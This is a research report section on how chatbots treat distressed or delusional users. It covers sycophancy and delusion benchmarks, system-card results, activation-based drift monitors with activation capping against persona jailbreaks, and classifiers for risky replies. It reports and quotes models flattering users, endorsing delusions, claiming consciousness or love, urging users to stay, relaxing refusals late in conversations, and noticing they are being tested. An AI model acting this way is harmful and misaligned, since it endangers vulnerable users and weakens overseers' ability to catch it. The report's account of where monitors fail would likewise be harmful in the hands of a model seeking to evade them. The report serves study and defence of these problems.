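The sycophancy results are more surprising, because Opus 4.5 did worst. In Anthropic's automated audits, one Claude model plays a user for dozens of exchanges and another grades the transcript. Opus 4.5 had scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 in those audits for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A model that rarely starts flattering a user can therefore still continue flattery that is already in the conversation.

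Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The company also notes that it did not filter the second set for bad replies. Some of those conversations may have needed no correction, so a score of 10% does not mean that Opus 4.5 failed in the other 90%. Haiku's higher score may also include unnecessary pushback.

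The lack of filtering probably accounts for part of the gap between the two tests. Another likely reason is that suicidal users often write something that calls for a different reply regardless of the earlier conversation, while users enjoying praise for a theory give the model no such cue.

### Results from 2026

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing how they tested it. The mental health sections of three Anthropic cards from 2026 report a test in which a Claude model plays a user in distress over several turns. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. These sections contain no prefilling results, so they do not show whether newer models would beat Opus 4.5's 10%.

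| Model | No system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60% | 94% |

The margins of error range from 6 to 14 percentage points, so most differences between models could be due to chance. Anthropic also sometimes revises the test, and its September card lists 100% instead of 96% for Fable 5 on Claude.ai. Because of these revisions, Opus 4.5's 86% score in 2025 does not establish that later models became worse. The difference between the columns is much clearer for the Fable models. On single messages that posed a possible risk, Fable 5 replied safely more than 99% of the time, even without a system prompt.

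Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports some regressions. The company's reviewers found that the underlying model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research has not shown that they work. The model was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis the user had not mentioned, but it was better at acknowledging a user's hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

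Anthropic added instructions against these faults to the Claude.ai system prompt before release. The instructions reduced the suggested substitutes and the diagnoses, but had less effect on replies that validated self-harm as an effective way of coping. The score of 96% may somewhat overstate how well the model does, because the company wrote the instructions after seeing how the model failed. The instructions also protect only people who use Anthropic's own product. If other companies build chatbots on the same model without comparable instructions, their users get something closer to the version that scored 58%.

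Later models had a different mix of faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes replies so long and roundabout that they might overwhelm someone who is struggling. It also describes the model noticing a problem but responding badly. When users described eating far too little, Opus 5 often calculated their calorie totals or body mass index to convince them that the problem was serious, although eating disorder experts advise against drawing attention to such numbers.

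Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model was more likely to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts. But across all kinds of harmful requests, reviewers found that it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" as a conversation went on. Fable 5's underlying model had done well in this respect. In tests on violent extremism, it continued to take simulated users' earlier requests into account when they proposed to "start fresh". A model can evidently learn to hold to a judgement over many turns, but this ability does not automatically carry over to the next release.

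### How models continue real delusional conversations

Independent researchers ran a similar test in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), using chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The logs came from the same collection that supplied the 28 behaviour codes described earlier. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, 12,591 messages in all. Each excerpt contained at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Fourteen of these are harmful or suspect, such as endorsing a delusion. The other two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective.

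At each user message in an excerpt, the tested model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply, discarded it, and returned to the original transcript for the next message. If a model corrected a false belief, the next transcript it received would therefore still contain the original reply endorsing that belief, presented as the model's own. The method repeatedly tests whether a model makes a first correction, but it cannot show whether the correction would last or how the user would have reacted.

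OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged the replies on the same 0-to-10 scale as in the earlier study. In the earlier work on these logs, GPT-5.1 had matched the majority of human labellers in 79.8% of cases, but its agreement with them was only moderate (0.51) after correcting for chance. Those labels did not cover the tested models' replies, and Moore and colleagues did not have people check them. The judge also comes from the company whose models did best. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but many of the differences are large.

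The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each of four of the behaviours. Higher figures are worse in the first three columns and better in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
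| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Comparing the tested models with the first row exaggerates their improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, it endorsed delusions in 37% of replies instead of 85%. Part of this drop is expected because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had misbehaved. The original chatbot may also have had a system prompt or memories of earlier sessions that the replay lacked, in which case the test understates the problem in real products. Comparing the newer models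 with the re-run GPT-4o gives a fairer measure of progress.

By that measure, GPT-5.4 was much better on all four behaviours. But newer models were not consistently better. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo in the first three columns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed romantic interest about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Larger models were not consistently better either. Qwen3.5-9B showed fewer of the harmful behaviours than the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, although it also almost never discouraged self-harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest a third as often as the larger Opus 4.7, but the two endorsed delusions at about the same rate. This only partly fits Anthropic's account of Haiku as a model trained to push back, because Haiku was no better than Opus at resisting false beliefs.

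More reasoning before the reply made little difference. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours 2.6 percentage points less often, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.5-397B's reasoning helps explain why, since it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case, the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

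When the researchers added 350 messages from the same conversation before an excerpt, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier bad replies by holding the number of bad replies constant. Another 100 messages still increased romantic and other relationship behaviours by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviours by about 4, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. A model's tendency to stay consistent with its own bad replies therefore cannot be the only reason it fails to recover.

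In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. GPT-5.4, a later model, still got worse as conversations grew, so an average like OpenAI's can depend heavily on which conversations a company tests and what it counts as a failure.

The sample was small, at eighteen people, but leaving out any one of them did not reverse the main comparisons between models. The researchers also replaced real names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles, which may have been a clue that the model was being tested.

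### Models that write the whole conversation themselves

In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, each model wrote all of its own earlier replies, so the results do not depend on another model's mistakes. The simulated users began calm, then went through mild distress (negative feelings, but coping) and moderate distress (interference with sleep or concentration) before reaching the final stage. Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked a sample of the users' messages. Their ratings agreed closely with the intended levels of distress (0.81), but less closely on whether a message was delusional (0.57).

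The researchers varied how long users stayed at the mild and moderate levels, but this had no noticeable effect on the average outcome. The choice of model mattered far more. On a schedule with four turns at each level, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested outside help to 67% of delusional users at the first sign of mild distress, and to nearly all of them by the eighth turn. The rates for OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B stayed close to zero throughout.

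Neither pattern shows a model recovering, because Haiku reacted so early that it had little to recover from and the two weaker models hardly changed course. Haiku confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of its turns in these conversations, but endorsed them in 11.9% of its replies in DelusionEval, where it had to continue from another chatbot's replies. The two studies used different judges and definitions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is consistent with bad earlier replies making it harder for a model to give good ones.

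The study also complicates Anthropic's trade-off between warmth and pushback. Haiku's replies were more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5's, averaging 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, but both models almost never confirmed the delusion. Human raters agreed poorly about dismissiveness, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, GPT-5.5's results suggest that a model can resist a delusion without being as dismissive as Haiku. When the open-weight models validated a delusional user's feelings, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm 73% to 81% of the time.

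### Recognizing distress without acting on it fully

Aquilina and colleagues found that models could correctly rate a delusional user's distress without changing how they replied. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of the same problem in 25 recent models. The *DistressBench* researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. For each conversation, a clinician finalized a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a specific crisis service. The tested model wrote every reply, and three LLM judges checked its last reply against the list. Agreement between the judges' combined verdicts and individual clinicians was 0.73, somewhat higher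 than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.64).

In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinician had specified for getting help. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

In 94.5% of the 200 incomplete cases the team examined, the model still offered some route to human help during the conversation, and in 82% it did so in the final reply. In about a fifth of the incomplete cases with several turns, the model had suggested a route earlier but omitted it from the last reply. The usual fault was incomplete or generic advice, which is less serious than offering no referral but could still matter to someone who needs a particular service that night.

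Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving active support. The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model met 74.6% of the calming requirements, so current technology can do better than the median.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether models failed because they could not tell a better reply from a worse one. They paired replies that had missed a requirement with replies that met it, and asked the model that had missed it which message was better to send. In another version, they told the model the requirement and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the missed requirements, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the requirement when told what it was, but did not prefer that reply when asked which was better to send. The model could not tell which reply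 met the requirement for only 4%.

Models often defended the omission as correct, including in 39% of cases where the missing step was a route to help. Some of this may be due to style, since models chose the fuller reply 34% of the time when another model had written it, but 10% of the time when it was the clinician's reference reply. But if a model rates its incomplete reply as the better one, asking it to check its own work may not improve the next reply.

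Clinicians may not all side with the benchmark on these disagreements. Longer replies tended to score higher, and the top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length. It fell to seventh after adjustment for length. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, criticized Opus 5 for replies that were too long for a person in crisis. The researchers found only weak evidence that the scores track clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

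A system can also react to the wrong signal. One tested service returned an empty reply in 7.5% of all conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

DistressBench provides less evidence on whether models get worse as a conversation continues. Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on those with one, but the longer conversations may have been harder. The researchers also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by drawing the model into sycophancy. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they do not show when each one went wrong.

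An attempt to find the turn at which replies got worse failed because clinicians could not agree on turn-by turn ratings of the shorter conversations. Their agreement was 0.03, barely above chance, although they agreed reasonably well about the final replies. Without more consistent labels, researchers cannot reliably measure whether a model changes course at the right moment.

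## Reading the model's internal activity for signs of drift

Besides reading the conversation, a developer can examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. These numbers carry information about the topic, the tone and the kind of character the model is playing, so a change in them during a session can be a sign of drift.

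### How to measure a trait

Suppose a developer wants to measure flattery. They have the model answer the same questions with instructions to flatter the user and again with instructions to be candid, and they record its activations both times. The difference between the two averages is a *trait direction*, v:

v = (average activation in flattering replies) − (average activation in candid replies)

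For a new reply with average activation h, the *projection* measures how far the reply lies along that direction:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length of v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If the flattering replies average (5, 6, 1) and the candid ones average (2, 2, 1), then v is (3, 4, 0) and its length is 5. The candid average has a projection of 2.8 and the flattering average has a projection of 7.8. Suppose the chatbot's second reply in a session has the activation (2, 3, 4) and its twentieth has (4, 5, 0). Their projections are 3.6 and 6.4, so the chatbot has moved most of the way towards flattery. The third number changed more than the others, but it doesn't affect the result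 because its average is the same for flattering and candid replies.

This calculation takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while a 32-billion-parameter model needs roughly 32 billion to produce the token. A developer could therefore afford to run it on every turn of every session, which would be expensive with an LLM judge.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the method to character traits, including sycophancy, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait and can be used to control the trait as well as monitor it. A technique called *steering* suppresses the trait by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the activations while the model writes. Other researchers have since combined several directions, so a monitor could in principle track flattery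 and claims of sentience at the same time. But each direction measures only the trait that someone chose in advance.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general signal, the distance between a model's current character and its default one. They used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote 1,200 replies in each role. A language model checked which replies adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those replies.

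They then calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, and the order of the roles was very similar across models (correlations above 0.92). The models' default character was almost at the consultant end. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default character minus the average of the fully adopted roles. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default, and a drop is the warning sign of drift.

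Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the default, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a much stronger push, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. This prose resembles the talk of awakening and consciousness that Moore and colleagues found throughout the logs of harmed users, although Lu and colleagues did not test the axis on such logs.

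A model can move towards the default without becoming cold. When the researchers steered *base models*, which have not yet been trained as assistants, in that direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a spiritual purpose.

### Which conversations move a model away from its default

To measure drift during a session, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed close to their default when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it when discussing emotional problems and the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

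The lowest projections followed user messages such as disclosures of emotional vulnerability and demands that the model describe its own experience. Both are common in the conversations this report covers. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations or edits kept the models near their default.

The researchers also found that the meaning of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position depended mainly on the latest message, although that message was itself a product of the conversation so far. A monitor that uses the axis would partly measure what the user is talking about, which a text classifier can do without access to activations.

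This also means that the projection can return to normal while a harmful pattern continues. In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its projection fell. Several ordinary how-to questions brought it back up, after which Qwen refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. That recovery was welcome, but ordinary requests can also be part of a harmful pattern. If a man drafting a letter to a space agency about his new law of physics asks a chatbot to tighten the second paragraph, that is the kind of task that keeps a model near its default. The chatbot could edit the letter while its projection stayed normal.

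Models may drift even when coding, if the session is long enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary did not reliably reverse the drift. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner, but it also affected models that had barely drifted, so it seems to work as a general reset. The conversations in *The Assistant Axis* were much shorter, which may explain why models appeared stable while coding in that study.

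### Whether drift predicts harm

A chatbot can leave its default character without hurting anyone, for instance by telling a bedtime story as a pirate. Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether leaving that character was linked to harmful responses. The model took on a role and answered a harmless question in the first turn, then received a harmful request in the second, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. It complied more often when its projection in the first turn was lower, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

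These correlations mean the projection accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the default. Models near the default end very rarely gave harmful answers, which suggests drift makes such answers possible but not certain.

The experiment measured compliance with dangerous requests, so its result may not apply to sycophancy. The traits closest to Llama's default character included "supportive", "generous" and "diplomatic", so a chatbot that praises a reckless business plan in a friendly, professional tone may not have drifted from that character. To detect sycophancy, a direction built for that trait would be more suitable, while the Assistant Axis seems better suited to detecting chatbots that claim to be in love or to have become conscious.

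Therapy-like conversations pose the opposite problem, because they lower the projection even when the replies are good. A threshold low enough to ignore ordinary emotional talk might miss harmful conversations, and a higher one could flag users for describing a bad week. Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis to monitor deployed models in real time, but they did not measure how many harmful conversations it would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

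### Capping activations

The same measurement can also change the reply. *Activation capping* stops a model's projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a fixed value. Despite its name, it sets a floor. With the axis v scaled to a length of 1 and a threshold τ, it works as follows for each token:

1. Calculate the projection of the activation h, which is now simply h · v.
2. If the projection is at or above τ, leave the activation unchanged.
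3. If it is below τ, add just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

In one formula:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2 and the projection is 1.5, the minimum is −0.5, so the formula adds 0.5v and the projection becomes 2. With a projection of 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set each model's threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections recorded while building the axis, close to the average for the model's default character.

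They tested the method on 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with it. The researchers found no overall loss of ability in tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. But they chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

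The evidence on vulnerable users consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that he was awakening an AI and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". In another, a user spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama replied that this meant leaving pain and heartache behind. In a third, Qwen promised to be with an isolated user forever. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping switched on, Qwen responded more cautiously to the claims about consciousness and gently encouraged the isolated user to have contact with other people. Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

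These replays are encouraging, but they cannot show how often capping would help. The capped model wrote every reply from the start, so the replays tested only whether capping prevents a bad conversation. A prefilling test would check whether capping can also correct one that already contains thirty flattering replies.

Capping also does not detect anything about the user. It might improve what a suicidal person reads, but it would not alert anyone that the person is in danger. A developer could not simply treat each correction as an alarm, because many ordinary replies must fall below a threshold set near the default character's average.

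Each new model needs its own axis, layers and threshold. Playing all 275 roles takes 330,000 replies per model. A large developer can easily generate that many, but it has to repeat the work and check the result whenever it replaces its model. The three models in the study were also well behind the frontier, and none used extended reasoning before replying, so the settings for Llama 3.3 may not apply at all to a chatbot released in late 2026.

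### Finding signals that nobody chose in advance

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into many recurring patterns, called features, without anyone naming a trait first. Researchers usually apply it to one token at a time, which produces thousands of readings for even a short transcript, many of them about grammar. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that averaged the activations over a whole turn before applying the autoencoder. This suits interaction patterns better because they consist of turns.

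In one example, a small Qwen model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features for single tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest feature for the turn concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of features, it chose the turn-level set as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the turn-level features were less precise, identifying the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the token-level features. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. A similar feature for endorsing a false theory would be very useful, but a physics theory is much harder to check than a number puzzle.

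Features also complicate the idea of a single Assistant Axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that steering individual features connected with storytelling could move a model between answering as an assistant and playing a role. Most of these features were almost inactive when the model answered normally. The paper uses a direction like the Assistant Axis only as a measure, not as the one true representation of the assistant. Its results suggest that role-play and storytelling share some internal mechanisms. This might help detect a failure seen in DelusionEval, where Qwen3.5-397B justified harmful replies by treating a real user's delusion as fiction, though nobody appears to have tested such a detector.

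Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary sentences. The tool uses two more copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second copy recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

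A description can be false even when the model's activation can be reconstructed well from it, so the researchers checked some descriptions by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the tool's description included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead.

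The tool can also reveal what a model assumes about the user. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. It answered one message that involved suicide and self-harm in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. In all five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, references to the other language appeared well before the model wrote in it. This is direct evidence that internal activity can give earlier warning than text. The projections in *The Assistant Axis* don't provide such evidence because they average over a reply that the model has already written. A developer could still check that reply before showing it to the user.

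The descriptions sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the conversation. Their general themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over neighbouring tokens. But the tool generates hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that this made it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A projection that takes little compute could perhaps select the few turns worth describing.

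### What has reached deployment

Anthropic has used its translation tool to audit new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and a monitor that reads only text may miss more.

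It is unclear whether any developer monitors a deployed chatbot's activations for signs of harm to users' well-being. Lindsey's team is concentrating on misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and Lindsey justifies the work by citing cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has run its translation tool on real Claude.ai conversations from users who allowed their data to be used for training, but the published result is about how often Claude appeared to believe it was being tested, which was less than 1% of the time.

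The company's audits before release use internal readings in a similar way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, explains that for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires evidence that the internal state influenced the model's behavior. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored that high. The same scale could distinguish a chatbot that only registers a user's despair from one whose reply is influenced by it.

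Internal monitoring may help vulnerable users most by detecting when a model has registered that a user is in danger but responds as if she were safe. A text monitor may miss a model's intention to cheat on a task, but it can detect flattery, which is visible in the text. It cannot tell whether a model writing a cheerful notice to find a user's dog a new home has registered that she is in danger. Aquilina and colleagues had to ask their models to assess the user to find this kind of gap, whereas an internal monitor might find it without interrupting the conversation. No published study appears to have tried this with distressed users.

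Only someone who runs the model can try to read its internal activity. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model normally receives only the text of each reply, so its users depend on whatever internal monitoring the developer chooses to do.

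## Classifiers and second models that watch the conversation

A monitor that reads text works with any chatbot, including one a company rents from another developer, because the company already has the messages. What the monitor can catch depends on which messages it receives and how quickly it has to answer.

### What a monitor reads and when it acts

In one conversation, a woman mentions that she no longer sees the point of things and later asks for a cheerful notice to rehome her dog. In another, a chatbot encourages a man's new law of physics. Different monitors would catch different parts of these conversations.

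| Text the monitor reads | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | The woman's remark, at the moment she makes it | The danger in her later request, or anything the chatbot does wrong |
| The chatbot's draft reply | A claim to be conscious or in love, a plea to keep talking | That the woman is in distress, or that this is the thirtieth compliment in a row |
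| The whole session so far | Both of the above, and the link between them | Earlier sessions and the user's life outside the chat |

A monitor that rereads the whole session at every turn needs far more computation than one that reads only the newest turn. Over a 100-turn session, the first processes 5,050 turns and the second processes 100. Storing intermediate results reduces the difference but does not remove it.

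Monitors also differ in when they run. One that runs before the user sees a reply can block or replace it, but the user has to wait for the check. One that runs afterwards causes no delay and can still influence the next turn or trigger a crisis banner. Letting one more bad reply through may matter little for a slow pattern such as dependence, but it may matter a great deal if the user is suicidal. Other monitors run in batches days or weeks later to measure how common a problem is, which is too late to help the user.

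### Microsoft's eight risky behaviours

The most detailed test of a monitor that judges only the chatbot's side comes from a team at Microsoft. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight behaviours:

- claiming to be conscious, or to want freedom or continued existence
- claiming a human past, such as a childhood or a sister
- claiming a body, a physical location or bodily senses
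- claiming real emotions, such as missing the user
- asking the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to spy on someone or get into their accounts

The researchers chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, could be defined narrowly, and are visible in a single reply. They did not try to detect harm itself. Whether an affectionate message hurts someone depends on that person's circumstances and often on weeks of further conversation, and a monitor has access to neither. The chatbot's conduct is recorded, and the developer can change it. Judging replies also lets the company examine less of what users write about themselves.

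This choice leaves out a large part of the problem. A polite answer that overlooks signs that a user is suicidal would not trigger any of the eight detectors. Most delusional spirals would not trigger them either, because no detector covers flattery or the endorsement of a false belief. For example, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he was "not even remotely crazy" without claiming to have feelings or making a promise about the future. Of the six behaviours that Moore and colleagues found in the logs of all 19 harmed users, only talk of awakening and consciousness has a close counterpart on Microsoft's list.

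Akpinar and colleagues say the list is deliberately incomplete and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown which combinations of these behaviours predict harm to users. Showing this would require following people over time and measuring their well-being separately.

### How the detectors work

Public examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. A Microsoft tool called ASSERT turned each definition into 700 single messages and 300 conversations of up to six turns, all designed to provoke the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote most of the replies. GPT-5.4 then labelled every reply for seven of the behaviours, voting three times on each. DeepSeek judged privacy violations because GPT-5.4 did not reliably return verdicts on them.

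The resulting dataset had 47,062 replies and nearly 374,000 labels, only 2.7% of which were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. The team set aside part of this hand-checked sample for the final test and compared three main designs.

The cheapest is an *embedding classifier*. An embedding model converts a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers, x, that represents its meaning. For each behaviour, the classifier has a list of learned weights, w, and a constant, b, from which it calculates a probability:

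p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

It flags the reply if p exceeds a threshold. A small neural network trained on the same data was no better at ranking replies.

The second design is an LLM judge that takes the majority of three votes.

The third, a *cascade*, combines the two. The embedding classifier screens every reply, with its threshold set low enough to catch at least 90% of the real cases in a development sample. The judge then checks only the replies that the classifier passes on, and the cascade flags those that the judge also flags.

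The table gives averages over the eight behaviours. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. The researchers calculated it for each behaviour before averaging.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

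The cascade misses any case that either stage misses, so its recall is slightly lower than the judge's. Its precision is higher because a false alarm must pass both stages. These differences are small, and the test had few positive examples of some behaviours, so the saving in computation is the stronger argument for the cascade.

All the detectors did worst at detecting a chatbot's claims to have emotions, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. The definition includes "I feel sad about that" but excludes pleasantries such as "I'm happy to help" and any hedged or figurative language. Much of what a friendly chatbot writes falls between these examples, which may be why the detectors struggled. This weakness is important because chatbots' claims to have feelings are central to many cases of dependence.

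### How the detectors handled real conversations

The researchers also ran the detectors on WildChat, a collection of real chats from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models. In a random sample of 10,066 replies, judging all eight behaviours directly would have required about 80,500 assessments. The cascade's first stage passed only about 2,300 of these to the next stage, a reduction of 97.1%. In one flagged reply, the chatbot claimed that it used to have a Roblox account.

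The saving is larger than in the first test because risky replies are rare in ordinary traffic, though it is less certain how rare they are. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of the replies and the judge alone only 0.4%, even though the cascade is designed to flag only replies that its judge confirms. Random variation between runs of the judge could explain a small gap but is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

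On 177 chatbot replies that Moore and colleagues had published from harmed users' logs, human reviewers confirmed 96.6% of the cascade's flags and 65.6% of the embedding classifier's. The reviewers checked only replies that a detector had flagged, so it is unknown how many cases the detectors missed in these logs.

Role-play caused the detectors more trouble. The researchers tested them on 2,123 excerpts from Replika, a companion app, collected from Reddit for *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026). The LLM judge flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body. More than three quarters of the flagged replies narrated an action, such as a hug, between asterisks, as is usual in role-play, compared with only a quarter of the other replies.

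The classifiers flagged far fewer of them, perhaps because the researchers had excluded role-play from the training data. Checks on a small sample put the cascade's precision here at about 76%, with a wide margin of error. It is unclear whether the judge was right about the stage directions. They are harmless if both sides treat them as fiction, but some Replika users consider the app their spouse. Exempting role-play altogether would also exempt the replies in DelusionEval that treated a real user's delusion as a story.

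### Whether flags cluster within a conversation

If risky replies came at random, a monitor would learn little from seeing two in a row. Akpinar and colleagues tested this on 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from the DelusionEval logs. For each behaviour they calculated the *lift*:

lift = (share of flagged replies whose next reply is also flagged) / (share of all replies that are flagged)

A lift of 1 would mean that a flag does not help predict the next reply. The values ranged from about 3.6 for claimed emotions to 7.3 for asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected by chance. Privacy violations were too rare to include.

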